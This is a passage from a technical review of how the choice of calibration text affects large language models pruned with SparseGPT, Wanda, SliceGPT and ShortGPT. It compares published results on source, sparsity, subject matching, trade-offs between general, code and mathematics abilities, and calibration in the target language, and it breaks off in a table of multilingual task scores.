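Williams and Aletras describe "substantial variations in downstream task performance", while Xu and colleagues cite the same experiment for "only modest changes" in accuracy averaged over general benchmarks. Both descriptions fit the results. The large changes are on single benchmarks, between the best and worst of many calibration samples, and mostly under SparseGPT. The average over ten benchmarks changes by about two to four points between sources under SparseGPT, and by less than one point under Wanda for LLaMA and Vicuna. Those changes can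 reasonably be called modest for a general-purpose English model, but the average is not a reliable guide to performance on a particular task.

All five sources were in English and mostly prose, although RedPajama includes some code and scientific papers. The experiment therefore could not measure how much the scores would change with very different text.

### Sparsity and similarity to the training data

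Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models*, varied how much of the model they removed. They used DCLM-7B, whose training data is public, so they could also calibrate on that data. The other sources were C4, Wikipedia and SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. Each figure below is the mean accuracy on seven benchmarks after pruning with Wanda, averaged over 20 draws:

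| Pruning | C4 | Wikipedia | SlimPajama | DCLM's training data | Gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, unstructured | 69.43% | 69.07% | 69.26% | 69.62% | 0.55 |
| 60%, unstructured | 63.88% | 62.12% | 63.40% | 64.37% | 2.25 |
| 65%, unstructured | 57.22% | 53.97% | 56.10% | 58.14% | 4.17 |
| 50%, 4:8 pattern | 66.27% | 64.82% | 66.17% | 66.28% | 1.46 |
| 50%, 2:4 pattern | 62.52% | 61.03% | 62.31% | 62.88% | 1.85 |

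Below 50% sparsity, the gap was less than 0.1 points, probably because light pruning removes weights that matter little on any text, while heavier pruning must also remove weights that matter, so the calibration text affects which abilities lose more. A 2:4 pattern forces similar choices at 50% sparsity because it removes two weights from every block of four, even when all four are important. At 60% sparsity, pruning calibrated on Wikipedia or SlimPajama did worse than magnitude pruning.

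Ji and colleagues conclude that better calibration data can help more than a better pruning method. This holds for DCLM-7B at 60% sparsity, where the four sources differ by 2.25 points under Wanda, while three methods calibrated on C4 (Wanda, DSnoT and OWL) differ by 1.37. DSnoT exchanges some removed weights for kept ones after the first pruning, and OWL gives each layer its own sparsity. On LLaMA-2-7B, however, the method mattered more. The same sources differ by only 0.81 points under Wanda, and the methods differ by 2.97.

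They also propose that calibration text works better when it resembles the model's training data. To test this, they measured the Jaccard similarity of short runs of text (3-grams) between DCLM's training data and each other source. It was 0.070 for C4, 0.016 for SlimPajama and 0.008 for Wikipedia, and accuracy followed the same order. Wikipedia was the worst source despite its reputation for quality, so they reject quality as the main explanation. This result led them to calibrate on text the model generated itself, which a later section covers.

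Three sources and one model are weak evidence for a general rule, and some of the paper's own results complicate it. DCLM's training data was also the best of the four sources for LLaMA-2-7B under all three pruning methods, although Meta released that model before the DCLM collection existed. The collection may resemble Meta's undisclosed training data, since both probably draw on web crawls, or it may be good calibration text for some other reason. Ji and colleagues' experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

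### Alternatives to C4

Bandari and colleagues compared C4 with RedPajama, OSCAR (another web collection) and the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, papers and code. They pruned Llama 2-Chat 7B to 50% unstructured sparsity and tested it on nine benchmarks, three each for arithmetic, commonsense questions and natural language inference. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

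With Wanda, calibrating on the Pile gave an average accuracy of 38.19%, compared with 36.57% for C4. The dense model scored 45.42% before pruning. Two standard deviations across three random seeds were 0.29 points for the Pile and 0.41 for C4, so the Pile's lead of 1.62 points is probably real. With SparseGPT, the Pile led by 0.70 points, but two standard deviations were 0.45 points for the Pile and 0.63 for C4, so that lead may be chance.

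At 70% sparsity, the model pruned with Wanda had stopped working with every calibration set. Bandari and colleagues still present the Pile's lead over C4, which had grown to 17.13% against 12.75%, as a clear advantage. That lead comes entirely from the three inference benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%. The model calibrated with C4 scored 13% on one of them and zero on the other two, while the model calibrated with the Pile scored 32%, 12% and 9%. A score of zero on a test with three possible answers suggests that the model was no longer giving usable answers.

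More surprisingly, arithmetic problems made good general calibration text. Bandari and colleagues filled calibration sequences with questions and answers from each of the nine benchmarks and pruned with Wanda again. The arithmetic benchmark SVAMP gave the best average, ahead of the Pile by 0.52 points on Llama 2-Chat 7B and 2.21 on LLaMA-7B. The other two arithmetic sets came close to the Pile or slightly beat it, while e-SNLI, an inference set, was 2 to 3 points behind.

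The size of this advantage is uncertain. The dense Llama 2-Chat 7B that Bandari and colleagues tested solved only 5.76% of GSM8K problems and scored 51.22% on WinoGrande, barely above guessing, so neither benchmark could show much difference between calibration sets. On LLaMA-7B, about 40% of SVAMP's lead came from one inference benchmark. The pruned model scored 40.0% on it and the dense model 38.0%, but pruning is unlikely to have improved the model, so part of the lead is probably luck. The results show that C4 has no special advantage, and that a narrow set of arithmetic problems can work about as well as broad web text on these benchmarks.

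### Calibrating on the task itself

Bandari and colleagues found little sign that the best calibration text for a task is examples of that task, although it should be if pruning keeps the weights that the calibration text uses. On Llama 2-Chat 7B, a benchmark's own data gave the best score in only one case out of nine, CommonsenseQA. With ten calibration sets to choose from, chance alone would produce about one such match. On the arithmetic benchmark MAWPS, calibrating with the Pile gave 36.35%, compared with 33.46% for MAWPS's own data. On e-SNLI, the best calibration data was WinoGrande's fill-in-the-blank sentences, which gave 59.55%, compared with 55.41% for e-SNLI's own examples.

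Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, recommend tailoring calibration data to the task, but their averages do not support this for most of the benchmarks they tested. Six of their nine calibration sets came from benchmarks they also used as tests. WNLI, a pronoun puzzle, was the only one of these six where calibrating with the benchmark's own data gave the best score, and every score on it was below 50%. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, calibrating with its own data gave the lowest of the nine scores, 64.54%, and calibrating with science questions gave the highest, 68.80%.

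BoolQ is a similar case, because its questions come with passages from Wikipedia. At 60% sparsity under Wanda, DCLM-7B scored 72.05% on BoolQ after calibration on Wikipedia and 78.47% after calibration on C4. BoolQ alone accounts for about half of Wikipedia's deficit in the average score at that sparsity. Williams and Aletras found a similar drop with SparseGPT on LLaMA-7B, from 70.4% with C4 to 65.7% with Wikipedia, but Ji and colleagues saw no such drop on LLaMA-2-7B.

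By contrast, *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance* (2024), by Khanal and Capone, found that task-specific calibration data improves performance on specific tasks, according to Ji and colleagues. This result and that of Bandari and colleagues could both be right. Most of the benchmarks in Bandari and colleagues' experiment consist of short English questions, and processing ordinary English text may already use most of the weights those questions need. A task's own data would then help mainly when the task depends on activations that ordinary text rarely produces, as code or advanced mathematics might.

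Matching the topic also doesn't guarantee matching the statistics that a pruning method uses. Wanda measures the total strength of each input over all tokens. Most tokens in film reviews are common words and punctuation, so the few activations that help a model choose between "positive" and "negative" may contribute little to those totals.

### Which tasks are most sensitive

Ding and colleagues tested 24 datasets, more than the earlier studies. They averaged the results over SparseGPT, Wanda and a related method, RIA, at 25% and 50% sparsity. Sentiment classification tasks, in which the model labels a text as positive or negative, were the most sensitive to the choice of calibration set. The gap between the best and worst calibration sets was 7.9 points on IMDB film reviews and 6.3 on Yelp reviews, but only 1.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions.

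Ding and colleagues describe semantic similarity and logical reasoning as relatively robust, but some of those tasks were stable only because the model could not do them even before pruning. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, all nine calibration sets gave between 49.8% and 50.3%, about what guessing would give. MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, is in the same group, but its scores differed by 5.0 points. SciQ is better evidence of robustness, because its scores stayed around 90%.

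Individual models changed much more than the averages. These are results for Wanda:

| Model and test | Best calibration set | Worst calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, Yelp | WikiText, 74.18% | WNLI, 52.46% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Yelp | Penn Treebank, 96.90% | SST2, 50.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), ARC-Easy | C4, 66.58% | SST2, 35.69% |

Ding and colleagues developed neuron semantic attribution to explain the losses on sentiment. They ask the model to list the words in a review that reveal its tone, find the neurons whose activation is most concentrated on those words, and compare the activations before and after pruning. In one neuron of Llama-2-7B, the activation on the word "badly" fell from 0.2112 to 0.0084 after pruning with Wanda, using C4 as calibration data. This is a plausible account of how the model loses information about tone, but it does not establish the cause. Restoring the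 affected neurons and checking whether accuracy recovers would be a stronger test.

Some of the same losses could occur because pruning pushes the model towards one of the two answer words, without removing its ability to recognise a negative review. If half the reviews are positive, a model that gives the same answer to every review will score exactly 50.00%. LLaMA-7B scored 50.02% on Yelp with only 10% of its weights removed, so it was probably not doing the task to begin with. Counting how often the model gives each answer would help to show whether it has lost the ability or only changed how it answers.

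### How much text is enough

Williams and Aletras confirmed that SparseGPT needs more calibration text than Wanda. On LLaMA-7B, increasing the sample from one C4 sequence to 128 improved WikiText perplexity from 55.26 to 11.12 with SparseGPT, but only from 12.50 to 11.56 with Wanda. Wanda's accuracy levelled off after a few sequences, while SparseGPT's rose another 0.4 points with four times the standard amount of text.

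More calibration text does not make up for a poor source. Ji and colleagues used between 64 and 2,048 sequences from each of their four sources when pruning with the 2:4 pattern. Average accuracy changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the gaps between sources remained. Larger samples did reduce the standard deviation between draws.

The length of each sequence can matter more than the total number of tokens. Bandari and colleagues pruned Llama 2-Chat 7B with Wanda, using 128 C4 sequences each time. WikiText perplexity was 8.48 with 2,048 tokens per sequence and 29.22 with 128 tokens, compared with 6.94 for the dense model. A shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the reason, because the short sequences still contained 16,384 tokens in total, eight times as many as the single long sequence that was nearly enough for Wanda in Sun and colleagues' test. The first few tokens of a sequence often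 produce unusually large activations, and they make up a bigger share of short sequences, which may distort Wanda's norms. Ding and colleagues found that sequence length had little effect on average accuracy, so the large effect on perplexity may not carry over to all tasks.

Padding has a similar effect. When Bandari and colleagues put one GSM8K question in each sequence and filled the rest with padding tokens, the pruned model averaged 20.49% on their nine benchmarks. Random letters and digits gave a higher average, 27.79%, and filling the sequences with questions and answers gave 38.03%. They attribute the improvement over padded questions to the question-and-answer format, but that version also replaced the padding with real text, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the format contributed.

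### SliceGPT and ShortGPT

Most of these results concern methods that remove individual weights. *From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two structured methods on Tulu 3, an instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B with public training data. SliceGPT makes every layer narrower by removing the directions in which the activations vary least on the calibration text. ShortGPT removes whole layers, choosing those whose output is most similar to their input.

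SliceGPT was very sensitive to the source. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 52.06% when calibrated with the Penn Treebank, 55.06% with WikiText, 60.25% with Tulu's own training data, 62.06% with C4 and 64.31% with Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. This 12-point range is several times larger than the gaps that Williams and Aletras found between sources. The model's own training data came third, which is further evidence against a simple rule that text most similar to the training data is best.

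SliceGPT also needed more calibration text than usual. With Tulu's training data, accuracy rose from 54.76% with 128 examples to 59.24% with 512 and 60.25% with 1,024, but doubling the set again added only 0.35 points. A test with the standard 128 examples would therefore have underestimated the method's accuracy by more than five points. More examples may not help other structured methods as much. *NIRVANA* (2025) reports that adding calibration examples did not necessarily improve its pruning and may have introduced noise.

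The choice of text hardly affected ShortGPT. With all five sources, it ranked layers 23 to 28 as the least important, although their order varied a little. ShortGPT is probably less sensitive than SliceGPT because it has to estimate less from the text. It needs one score for each of 32 layers, and a small change in a score matters only if it moves a layer past the cutoff. SliceGPT, much like SparseGPT, has to estimate how thousands of activations vary together, and any error affects which directions it removes.

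The choice of calibration text affected SliceGPT most on a programming test, and barely changed its average over seven benchmarks. Ding, Zhao and colleagues calibrated SliceGPT on either C4 or Tulu's training data, then trained both pruned models further on Alpaca. The model calibrated on C4 averaged 67.23% on the seven benchmarks, and the one calibrated on Tulu's data averaged 67.94%. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming test, the C4 model scored 3.62% and the Tulu model 69.70%.

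## Trade-offs between general knowledge, mathematics and code

SliceGPT's average score did not reflect its loss of programming ability because HumanEval+ was not one of the seven benchmarks. Even when an average includes the affected task, a gain in one ability can offset a loss in another. Xu and colleagues measured both problems by pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B with many calibration sources and scoring four groups of abilities separately.

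### How averages hide losses

The four groups are general (LAMBADA and TriviaQA), commonsense (PIQA and ARC-Easy), code (HumanEval and MBPP) and mathematics (GSM8K and Minerva). At 40% sparsity under SparseGPT, two very different sources gave almost the same mean retention:

| Calibration source | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM (web pages) | 91.40% | 97.74% | 73.44% | 68.89% | 82.87% |
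| MBPP (short programs) | 76.53% | 96.06% | 91.39% | 67.40% | 82.85% |

The short calibration programs came from MBPP's training examples, which do not overlap with its test questions. Compared with calibrating on web pages, calibrating on these programs kept 18 points more of the model's coding ability and 15 points less of its general ability. The means differ by only 0.02 points, so the two kinds of data would look interchangeable from the mean alone.

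Evaluations of pruned models often leave out tasks that are sensitive to the choice of calibration data. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers usually judge a calibration set by WikiText perplexity or mean accuracy on commonsense benchmarks. Across seven single-source calibration sets at 40% sparsity, commonsense retention varied by only 2.3 points under SparseGPT, while general retention varied by 16.2, code by 19.4 and mathematics by 21.2. At 60% sparsity, models pruned with different calibration sets differed by 2.85 points in average commonsense accuracy but by 51.9 points in code retention.

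### Single sources and an equal mixture

At 60% sparsity, no single source kept all four abilities. The table compares C4, MetaMath (worked mathematics problems based on GSM8K's training questions) and a mixture. The mixture has the usual 128 sequences, split equally among general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics.

| Calibration set | General | Code | Mathematics | Mean of all four groups |
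|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% |

Commonsense retention was between 81% and 86% for all three sets. The standard deviation across eight random seeds was at most 1.3 points for any of these figures, so chance cannot explain the differences.

With C4 as calibration data, the model kept most of its commonsense score but could no longer program at all. The mixture's general retention was only one point lower than C4's, but its mathematics retention was 14 points lower than MetaMath's. The mixture has the highest mean partly because the mean weights the four groups equally. MetaMath would be the better choice for a model that only has to solve mathematics problems.

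Xu and colleagues also varied the make-up of the mixture. They removed one group of texts at a time and filled the space from the other three, and in separate runs they raised one group to half of the set. These are the retention figures for the ability that each group of texts is meant to protect:

| Share of the calibration set | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
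| One quarter | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| One half | 62.1% | 58.5% | 42.5% |

The first 32 sequences of code raised code retention by 32 points, and the next 32 raised it by only 6. General text and mathematics show the same diminishing returns. An equal mixture therefore does well, because adding more of one subject displaces more useful text from another. Giving half the calibration set to any one subject lowered mean retention by between 3.4 and 5.2 points. Shifting the shares by 15% lowered it by at most 1.5 points, so the exact proportions matter much less than including every subject.

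### The effect of sparsity

The mixture's lead over C4 under SparseGPT grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 at 60%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the lead was 3.1 points at 30%, 5.1 at 40%, 12.1 at 50% and 23.9 at 60%.

The lead grows because mathematics and code deteriorate much earlier than the other abilities when C4 is the calibration source. Xu and colleagues show this for LLaMA-3.1-8B under Wanda:

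| Pruning, calibrated on C4 | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, unstructured | 97.8% | 98.0% | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| 40%, unstructured | 91.1% | 96.5% | 77.7% | 64.7% |
| 50%, unstructured | 77.4% | 91.7% | 43.4% | 32.3% |
| 60%, unstructured | 41.7% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| 50%, 4:8 pattern | 58.0% | 85.3% | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| 50%, 2:4 pattern | 39.8% | 78.7% | 3.3% | 13.4% |

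Guessing explains only part of this contrast. It earns almost nothing on LAMBADA and TriviaQA, yet general retention also held up better than code.

The last row matters most for anyone who prunes to gain speed, because NVIDIA's sparse circuits need the 2:4 pattern. At 50% sparsity, that pattern did about as much damage as removing 60% of the weights with no required pattern, so even pruning that isn't unusually aggressive can cause severe losses.

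Under Wanda, the mixture has no clear advantage at low sparsity. At 40% sparsity, it retained 82.69% on average, compared with 82.46% for C4 and 85.33% for Wikipedia. Its lead over C4 was 4.8 points at 50% sparsity and 3.8 points at 60%.

### Other benchmarks and a larger model

A mixture that contains GSM8K and MBPP training examples has an obvious advantage on GSM8K and MBPP. To check for this, Xu and colleagues tested the models pruned with SparseGPT to 60% sparsity on nine benchmarks that they had used neither for calibration nor in the main experiment:

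| Calibration set | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 44.2% | 71.3% | 6.8% | 55.2% | 44.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.8% | 62.8% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| MetaMath | 52.6% | 64.4% | 29.7% | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| Equal mixture | 52.5% | 74.1% | 56.8% | 74.2% | 64.4% |

The mixture still had the highest mean, and calibrating on C4 still removed nearly all coding ability. However, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are a weak check on the coding results. They reuse problems from HumanEval and MBPP with stricter tests, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of programming.

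On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the results for general ability did not hold on new tests. On LAMBADA and TriviaQA, calibrating with C4 kept 15 points more general ability than calibrating with MetaMath, but it kept 8 points less on the new tests, SQuAD (questions about a passage) and WebQuestions (factual questions). The calibration sets' rankings on the old and new general tests were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.07), so the evidence that mathematics text harms this model's general ability depends on the choice of benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm does appear on the new tests, where C4 kept 59.9% of general ability, the mixture 51.0% and MetaMath 46.0%.

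Xu and colleagues repeated the main experiment on LLaMA-3.1-70B at 60% sparsity. The larger model lost less with every calibration set, and the trade-off was smaller but still present. When pruned using SparseGPT and C4, it kept 30% of its coding ability, while the smaller model kept almost none. The equal mixture averaged 75.15%, compared with 69.33% for MetaMath, the best single source, and 61.85% for C4.

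### SparseGPT and Wanda

On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity, mean retention ranged from 40.0% to 58.8% across calibration sets under SparseGPT, a spread of 18.8 points. Under Wanda, it ranged from 34.0% to 38.5%, a spread of 4.4 points. Part of the difference in spread could be a floor effect, because Wanda destroyed most of the model's coding and mathematical ability at that sparsity regardless of the calibration set.

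The 70B model is a better comparison, since it kept much of its ability under both methods:

| Calibration set | Code, SparseGPT | Code, Wanda | Mean, SparseGPT | Mean, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.2% | 37.9% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 44.5% | 69.3% | 64.3% |
| Mixture with extra code | 72.3% | 51.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| Equal mixture | 68.5% | 51.2% | 75.2% | 66.6% |

Replacing C4 with the code-heavy mixture raised code retention by 42 points under SparseGPT and by 14 under Wanda. The floor effect cannot explain this difference, so SparseGPT seems to depend more on its calibration text than Wanda does.

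With C4 as calibration data, SparseGPT kept more general ability than Wanda (80.2% against 76.3%) but less coding ability, even though it is the more elaborate method. This is consistent with SparseGPT's weight updates overfitting the calibration text, but it also chooses a different mask, which could also contribute to the difference.

Wanda is less sensitive to the calibration text than SparseGPT, but the text can still matter. On Qwen2.5-7B at 60% sparsity, the mixture led C4 by 13.9 points under Wanda and 23.9 under SparseGPT. Testing only Wanda on LLaMA-3.1-8B would suggest that the choice of text hardly matters.

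### Properties of the text

It would be useful to predict a calibration set's effect without pruning a model. Xu and colleagues measured six properties of 15 sources, including genre variety and the dense model's perplexity on the text. They correlated each property with retention in the four groups under both pruning methods at 40% sparsity, giving 48 correlations.

Nine of the 48 tests were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. Only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Under Wanda, sources with more repeated four-word phrases gave lower general retention, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The correlation stayed between −0.82 and −0.75 when any one source was left out.

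It is hard to tell from this result whether repetition does the harm, because the most repetitive sources were also narrow sets of exercises. The most repetitive was MBPP, where 92% of four-word phrases were repeats, followed by two sets of commonsense questions. The five least repetitive were DCLM, Wikipedia, C4, WikiText and arXiv papers, all of them ordinary running text. Removing duplicate phrases from one source and pruning again would test the effect of repetition more directly.

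Calibration text with higher perplexity under the dense model was associated with better general retention and worse mathematics retention when pruning with Wanda, and with worse code retention when pruning with SparseGPT. None of these correlations remained significant after the correction. They may also only reflect the type of text, since worked mathematics is more predictable than web pages: MetaMath has a perplexity of 2.2 and C4 has one of 8.3.

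### Calibrating on one subject

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, tested the trade-off at 50% sparsity with a set of questions for each subject: CommonsenseQA, MathQA for mathematics and CodeQA for code. They pruned the chat versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with SparseGPT and with Wanda's 4:8 pattern, and averaged the results over five seeds. These are the scores for LLaMA3-8B under SparseGPT. Unlike the figures from Xu and colleagues, they are absolute scores, not retention:

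| Calibration set | Perplexity | Commonsense | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 15.37 | 65.63% | 38.98% | 43.03% |
| WikiText | 20.15 | 41.85% | 19.18% | 15.34% |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.42 | 45.23% | 17.45% | 13.76% |
| MathQA | 23.87 | 39.62% | 23.56% | 14.21% |
| CodeQA | 23.14 | 38.95% | 16.82% | 19.28% |

Each subject's calibration set gave the best score on that subject but lowered scores on the other two compared with WikiText, for both models and both pruning methods. Scores rose by 3.4 to 4.6 points on the matching subject and fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points on the others. MathQA raised retention of mathematics from 49% to 60%, and CodeQA raised retention of code from 36% to 45%. All three subject sets also raised perplexity, so choosing calibration data by perplexity would have rejected them.

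The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because the scores are hard to reconcile with those in other studies. Guessing would earn about 36% on the seven commonsense benchmarks that He and colleagues used, so a score of 41.85% means the model had lost most of its ability. Sun and colleagues' LLaMA-7B kept 88% of its average score on a largely overlapping set of tests after Wanda pruning in a 4:8 pattern, whereas He and colleagues report 62% commonsense retention with the same pattern and WikiText as calibration data.

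Differences between models and tests might explain some of that gap, but they do not easily explain why some compressed models outscored the originals. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.73% on code when quantized using AWQ with CodeQA as calibration data, but He and colleagues report only 50.91% for the original model. Quantization is unlikely to improve coding by 18 points, so they may have measured the original models under different conditions. If so, the retention figures above are wrong too. Comparisons between two calibration sets for the same pruned model are more trustworthy because they do not depend on the original model's score.

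Models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer show a similar gain from mathematics text. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to prune one such model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to 50% sparsity. Calibrating on worked solutions from two mathematics datasets instead of C4 raised the pruned model's score from 78.3% to 86.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 21.7% to 31.3% on AIME, a harder competition. The unpruned model scored 92.3% on MATH500 and 43.8% on AIME.

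It is less clear whether the gain came at the expense of science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 26.6% to 24.4%, a difference of about 17 of 792 answers. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With Wanda, the same change of text raised the GPQA score from 16.9% to 26.9%. The score of a second model, based on LLaMA, fell from 14.1% to 9.5% with SparseGPT and rose from 8.6% to 9.6% with Wanda. Scores this far below guessing suggest that the pruned model often failed to reach a usable answer, so the test may measure its ability to finish its reasoning more than its knowledge of science.

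### Length, number and format of the examples

Mathematics performance is also more sensitive than other abilities to the amount of calibration text. With SparseGPT on LLaMA3-8B, He and colleagues report that it fell by 25.5% with short sequences and by 17.9% with few sequences. They tested lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens and between 16 and 256 sequences. Most abilities improved little once there were 64 to 128 sequences. Ding and colleagues found that sequence length had little effect on average accuracy, possibly because an average over mostly short English questions would not reflect a loss in mathematics.

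Shorter sequences and fewer sequences both reduce the total amount of text, so these experiments do not show whether sequence length itself matters. A fair test would keep the total number of tokens fixed by using more sequences when they are shorter.

Code behaved less predictably, at least under quantization. LLaMA3-8B quantized with AWQ scored 46.40% on code with 16 calibration sequences and 38.71% with 128. He and colleagues suggest that a larger set can include unhelpful sequences that distort the statistics for specialised tasks. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B quantized with 16 sequences scored higher on code than the dense model, so the pattern needs confirmation before anyone cuts the calibration set to that size.

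The difficulty of the calibration problems had a clearer effect. He et al. sorted problems into easy, medium and hard, and calibrated SparseGPT on each group. For LLaMA3-8B, calibrating on hard problems improved the mathematics score by 8.4% relative to calibrating on WikiText, and raised perplexity by 12.1%. A mixture of all three levels improved the mathematics score by 7.2% and raised perplexity only a third as much as the hard problems did.

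The same study also compared three formats of CommonsenseQA: questions alone, questions with answers, and questions with both answers and written-out reasoning. Including the reasoning gave the best results for all four compression methods, though the figures the study highlights come from quantization. With GPTQ on LLaMA3-8B, commonsense accuracy was 68.27% with reasoning and 63.21% with questions alone.

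Bandari and colleagues pruned Llama 2-Chat 7B with Wanda, using GSM8K answers in the calibration data. Adding written-out reasoning to the answers raised accuracy on SVAMP from 28.67% to 30.67% but lowered the average over nine benchmarks from 38.03% to 36.99%. Most of the loss was on language inference. Restricting the answers to exactly three, four or five steps made no consistent difference. Reasoning in the calibration text therefore seems to help tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but it can hurt others.

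### Is C4 good calibration text for code?

He et al. recommend C4 for preserving code at 50% sparsity, while Xu et al. found that calibrating on C4 left almost no coding ability at 60%. The details of their comparisons resolve most of this conflict.

C4's advantage over Wikipedia as calibration data for code is probably much smaller than He and colleagues describe in their text. The text gives LLaMA3-8B a code score of 44.29% with C4 and 34.83% with Wikipedia. In their main results table, 34.83% is the score for GPTQ calibrated on WikiText, but the matching C4 score is 35.80%. The highest C4 score for that model is 39.87%, with AWQ. The text and the table appear to be inconsistent, and the table implies a lead of about one point under quantization. Under pruning, C4 led WikiText by 0.54 points with SparseGPT and 0.42 with Wanda.

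They also drew this conclusion after comparing C4 only with WikiText and SlimPajama, neither of which consists mainly of code. C4 was the best of these three general sources by a small margin, but CodeQA, a source about code, was clearly better, with 19.28% under SparseGPT against 15.88% for C4.

The two studies roughly agree once their scores are converted to retention. Calibrating on C4 left LLaMA3-8B with about 37% of its code score at 50% sparsity under SparseGPT, and Xu and colleagues measured 43% for LLaMA-3.1-8B at the same sparsity under Wanda. Pruning to 50% thus removed more than half of the coding ability, and pruning to 60% removed nearly all the rest. Even at 40% sparsity under SparseGPT, C4 preserved less coding ability than any of the other six single sources that Xu and colleagues compared, though it was within half a point of Wikipedia and WikiText.

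### When matched data helps

The subject-matching results also seem to contradict Bandari and colleagues, who found that a benchmark's own data was rarely the best calibration set for it. One difference is that He and colleagues compared whole subjects, such as mathematics and code, while the earlier experiment also compared datasets within a subject. Its alternatives to GSM8K as calibration data for GSM8K included two other sets of school arithmetic, which probably exercise much the same weights.

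The earlier results agree more closely when grouped by subject. Llama 2-Chat 7B averaged 28.1% on SVAMP when Bandari and colleagues calibrated on one of the three arithmetic sets and 24.8% when they used one of the six other task sets. On MAWPS, the averages were 33.8% and 28.9%. These gains of three to five points are about as large as those He and colleagues report. Matching the subject did not help with language inference on e-SNLI, where calibrating on the three inference sets gave slightly lower average scores than calibrating on the arithmetic or commonsense sets.

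The tasks also differ. The earlier experiment included no code tasks, where matching should help most, and its dense model could barely solve GSM8K problems.

The benefit of calibrating on code can also depend on the pruning method. Xu and colleagues found that at 40% sparsity under SparseGPT, calibrating on MBPP's training examples kept 91.4% of coding ability, compared with 72.3% for Wikipedia. Under Wanda, the MBPP examples kept 80.6% and Wikipedia 81.3%. Bandari and colleagues used Wanda for all their tests of task data, so they were less likely to see a large benefit.

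Broad calibration text that already covers a subject can also work as well as text matched to that subject. On both SVAMP and MAWPS, calibrating with the Pile gave better results than the three arithmetic sets did on average.

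## Choosing the language of the calibration text

The standard calibration set is almost entirely English, but many pruned models are multilingual. Someone pruning a model for French speakers has to decide whether to calibrate it on French. *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning* (Kurz, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of choice with Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. It does not include French, so Spanish is the closest guide.

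They used the chat versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Aya 23 (8 and 35 billion), a family of models built for multilingual use. They pruned every model to 50% unstructured sparsity with Wanda or SparseGPT. For the smaller models, each calibration set had 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, and they repeated every run five times.

### Perplexity in the target language

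These are the perplexities of Llama 3 8B in the six languages other than English:

| Language | Dense | SparseGPT, English text | SparseGPT, same language | Wanda, English text | Wanda, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.7 | 39.8 | 19.1 | 44.5 | 30.1 |
| Chinese | 14.2 | 32.4 | 22.3 | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| German | 10.7 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Russian | 9.2 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
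| Spanish | 12.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| Swahili | 11.6 | 33.6 | 16.1 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Calibrating on a language always gave the lowest perplexity in that language, with both methods and both of the smaller models. Calibrating on English raised perplexity least in Spanish and German, and nearly tripled it in Arabic and Swahili under SparseGPT. Switching from English to the target language again helped more with SparseGPT than with Wanda. In Arabic, it removed 79% of the increase in perplexity under SparseGPT and 47% under Wanda.

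*Language-Specific Pruning for Efficient Reduction of Large Language Models* (Shamrai, 2024) had earlier reported the same pattern for Ukrainian. LLaMA 2 7B had a perplexity of 8.27 on Ukrainian text before pruning. After SparseGPT removed half the weights, perplexity was 15.01 with C4 as calibration data and 9.65 with Ukrainian text. On both LLaMA models, SparseGPT did worse than Wanda with English calibration text and better with Ukrainian, which would be expected if its weight updates rely on correlations specific to the calibration language. Mistral 7B does not fit this explanation, because SparseGPT did better than Wanda on it with either text. Shamrai measured only perplexity. The Ukrainian calibration and test passages also came from the same corpus, so part of the gain may come from matching the kind of text rather than the language.

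### Performance on tasks

The gains on tasks were much smaller and less regular. Kurz and colleagues used translated versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and Belebele, a reading test with the same 900 questions in every language. Averaging their scores for Llama 3 8B over the tested languages gives:

| Pruning and calibration text | ARC | HellaSwag | Belebele | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 38.0% | 43.9% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
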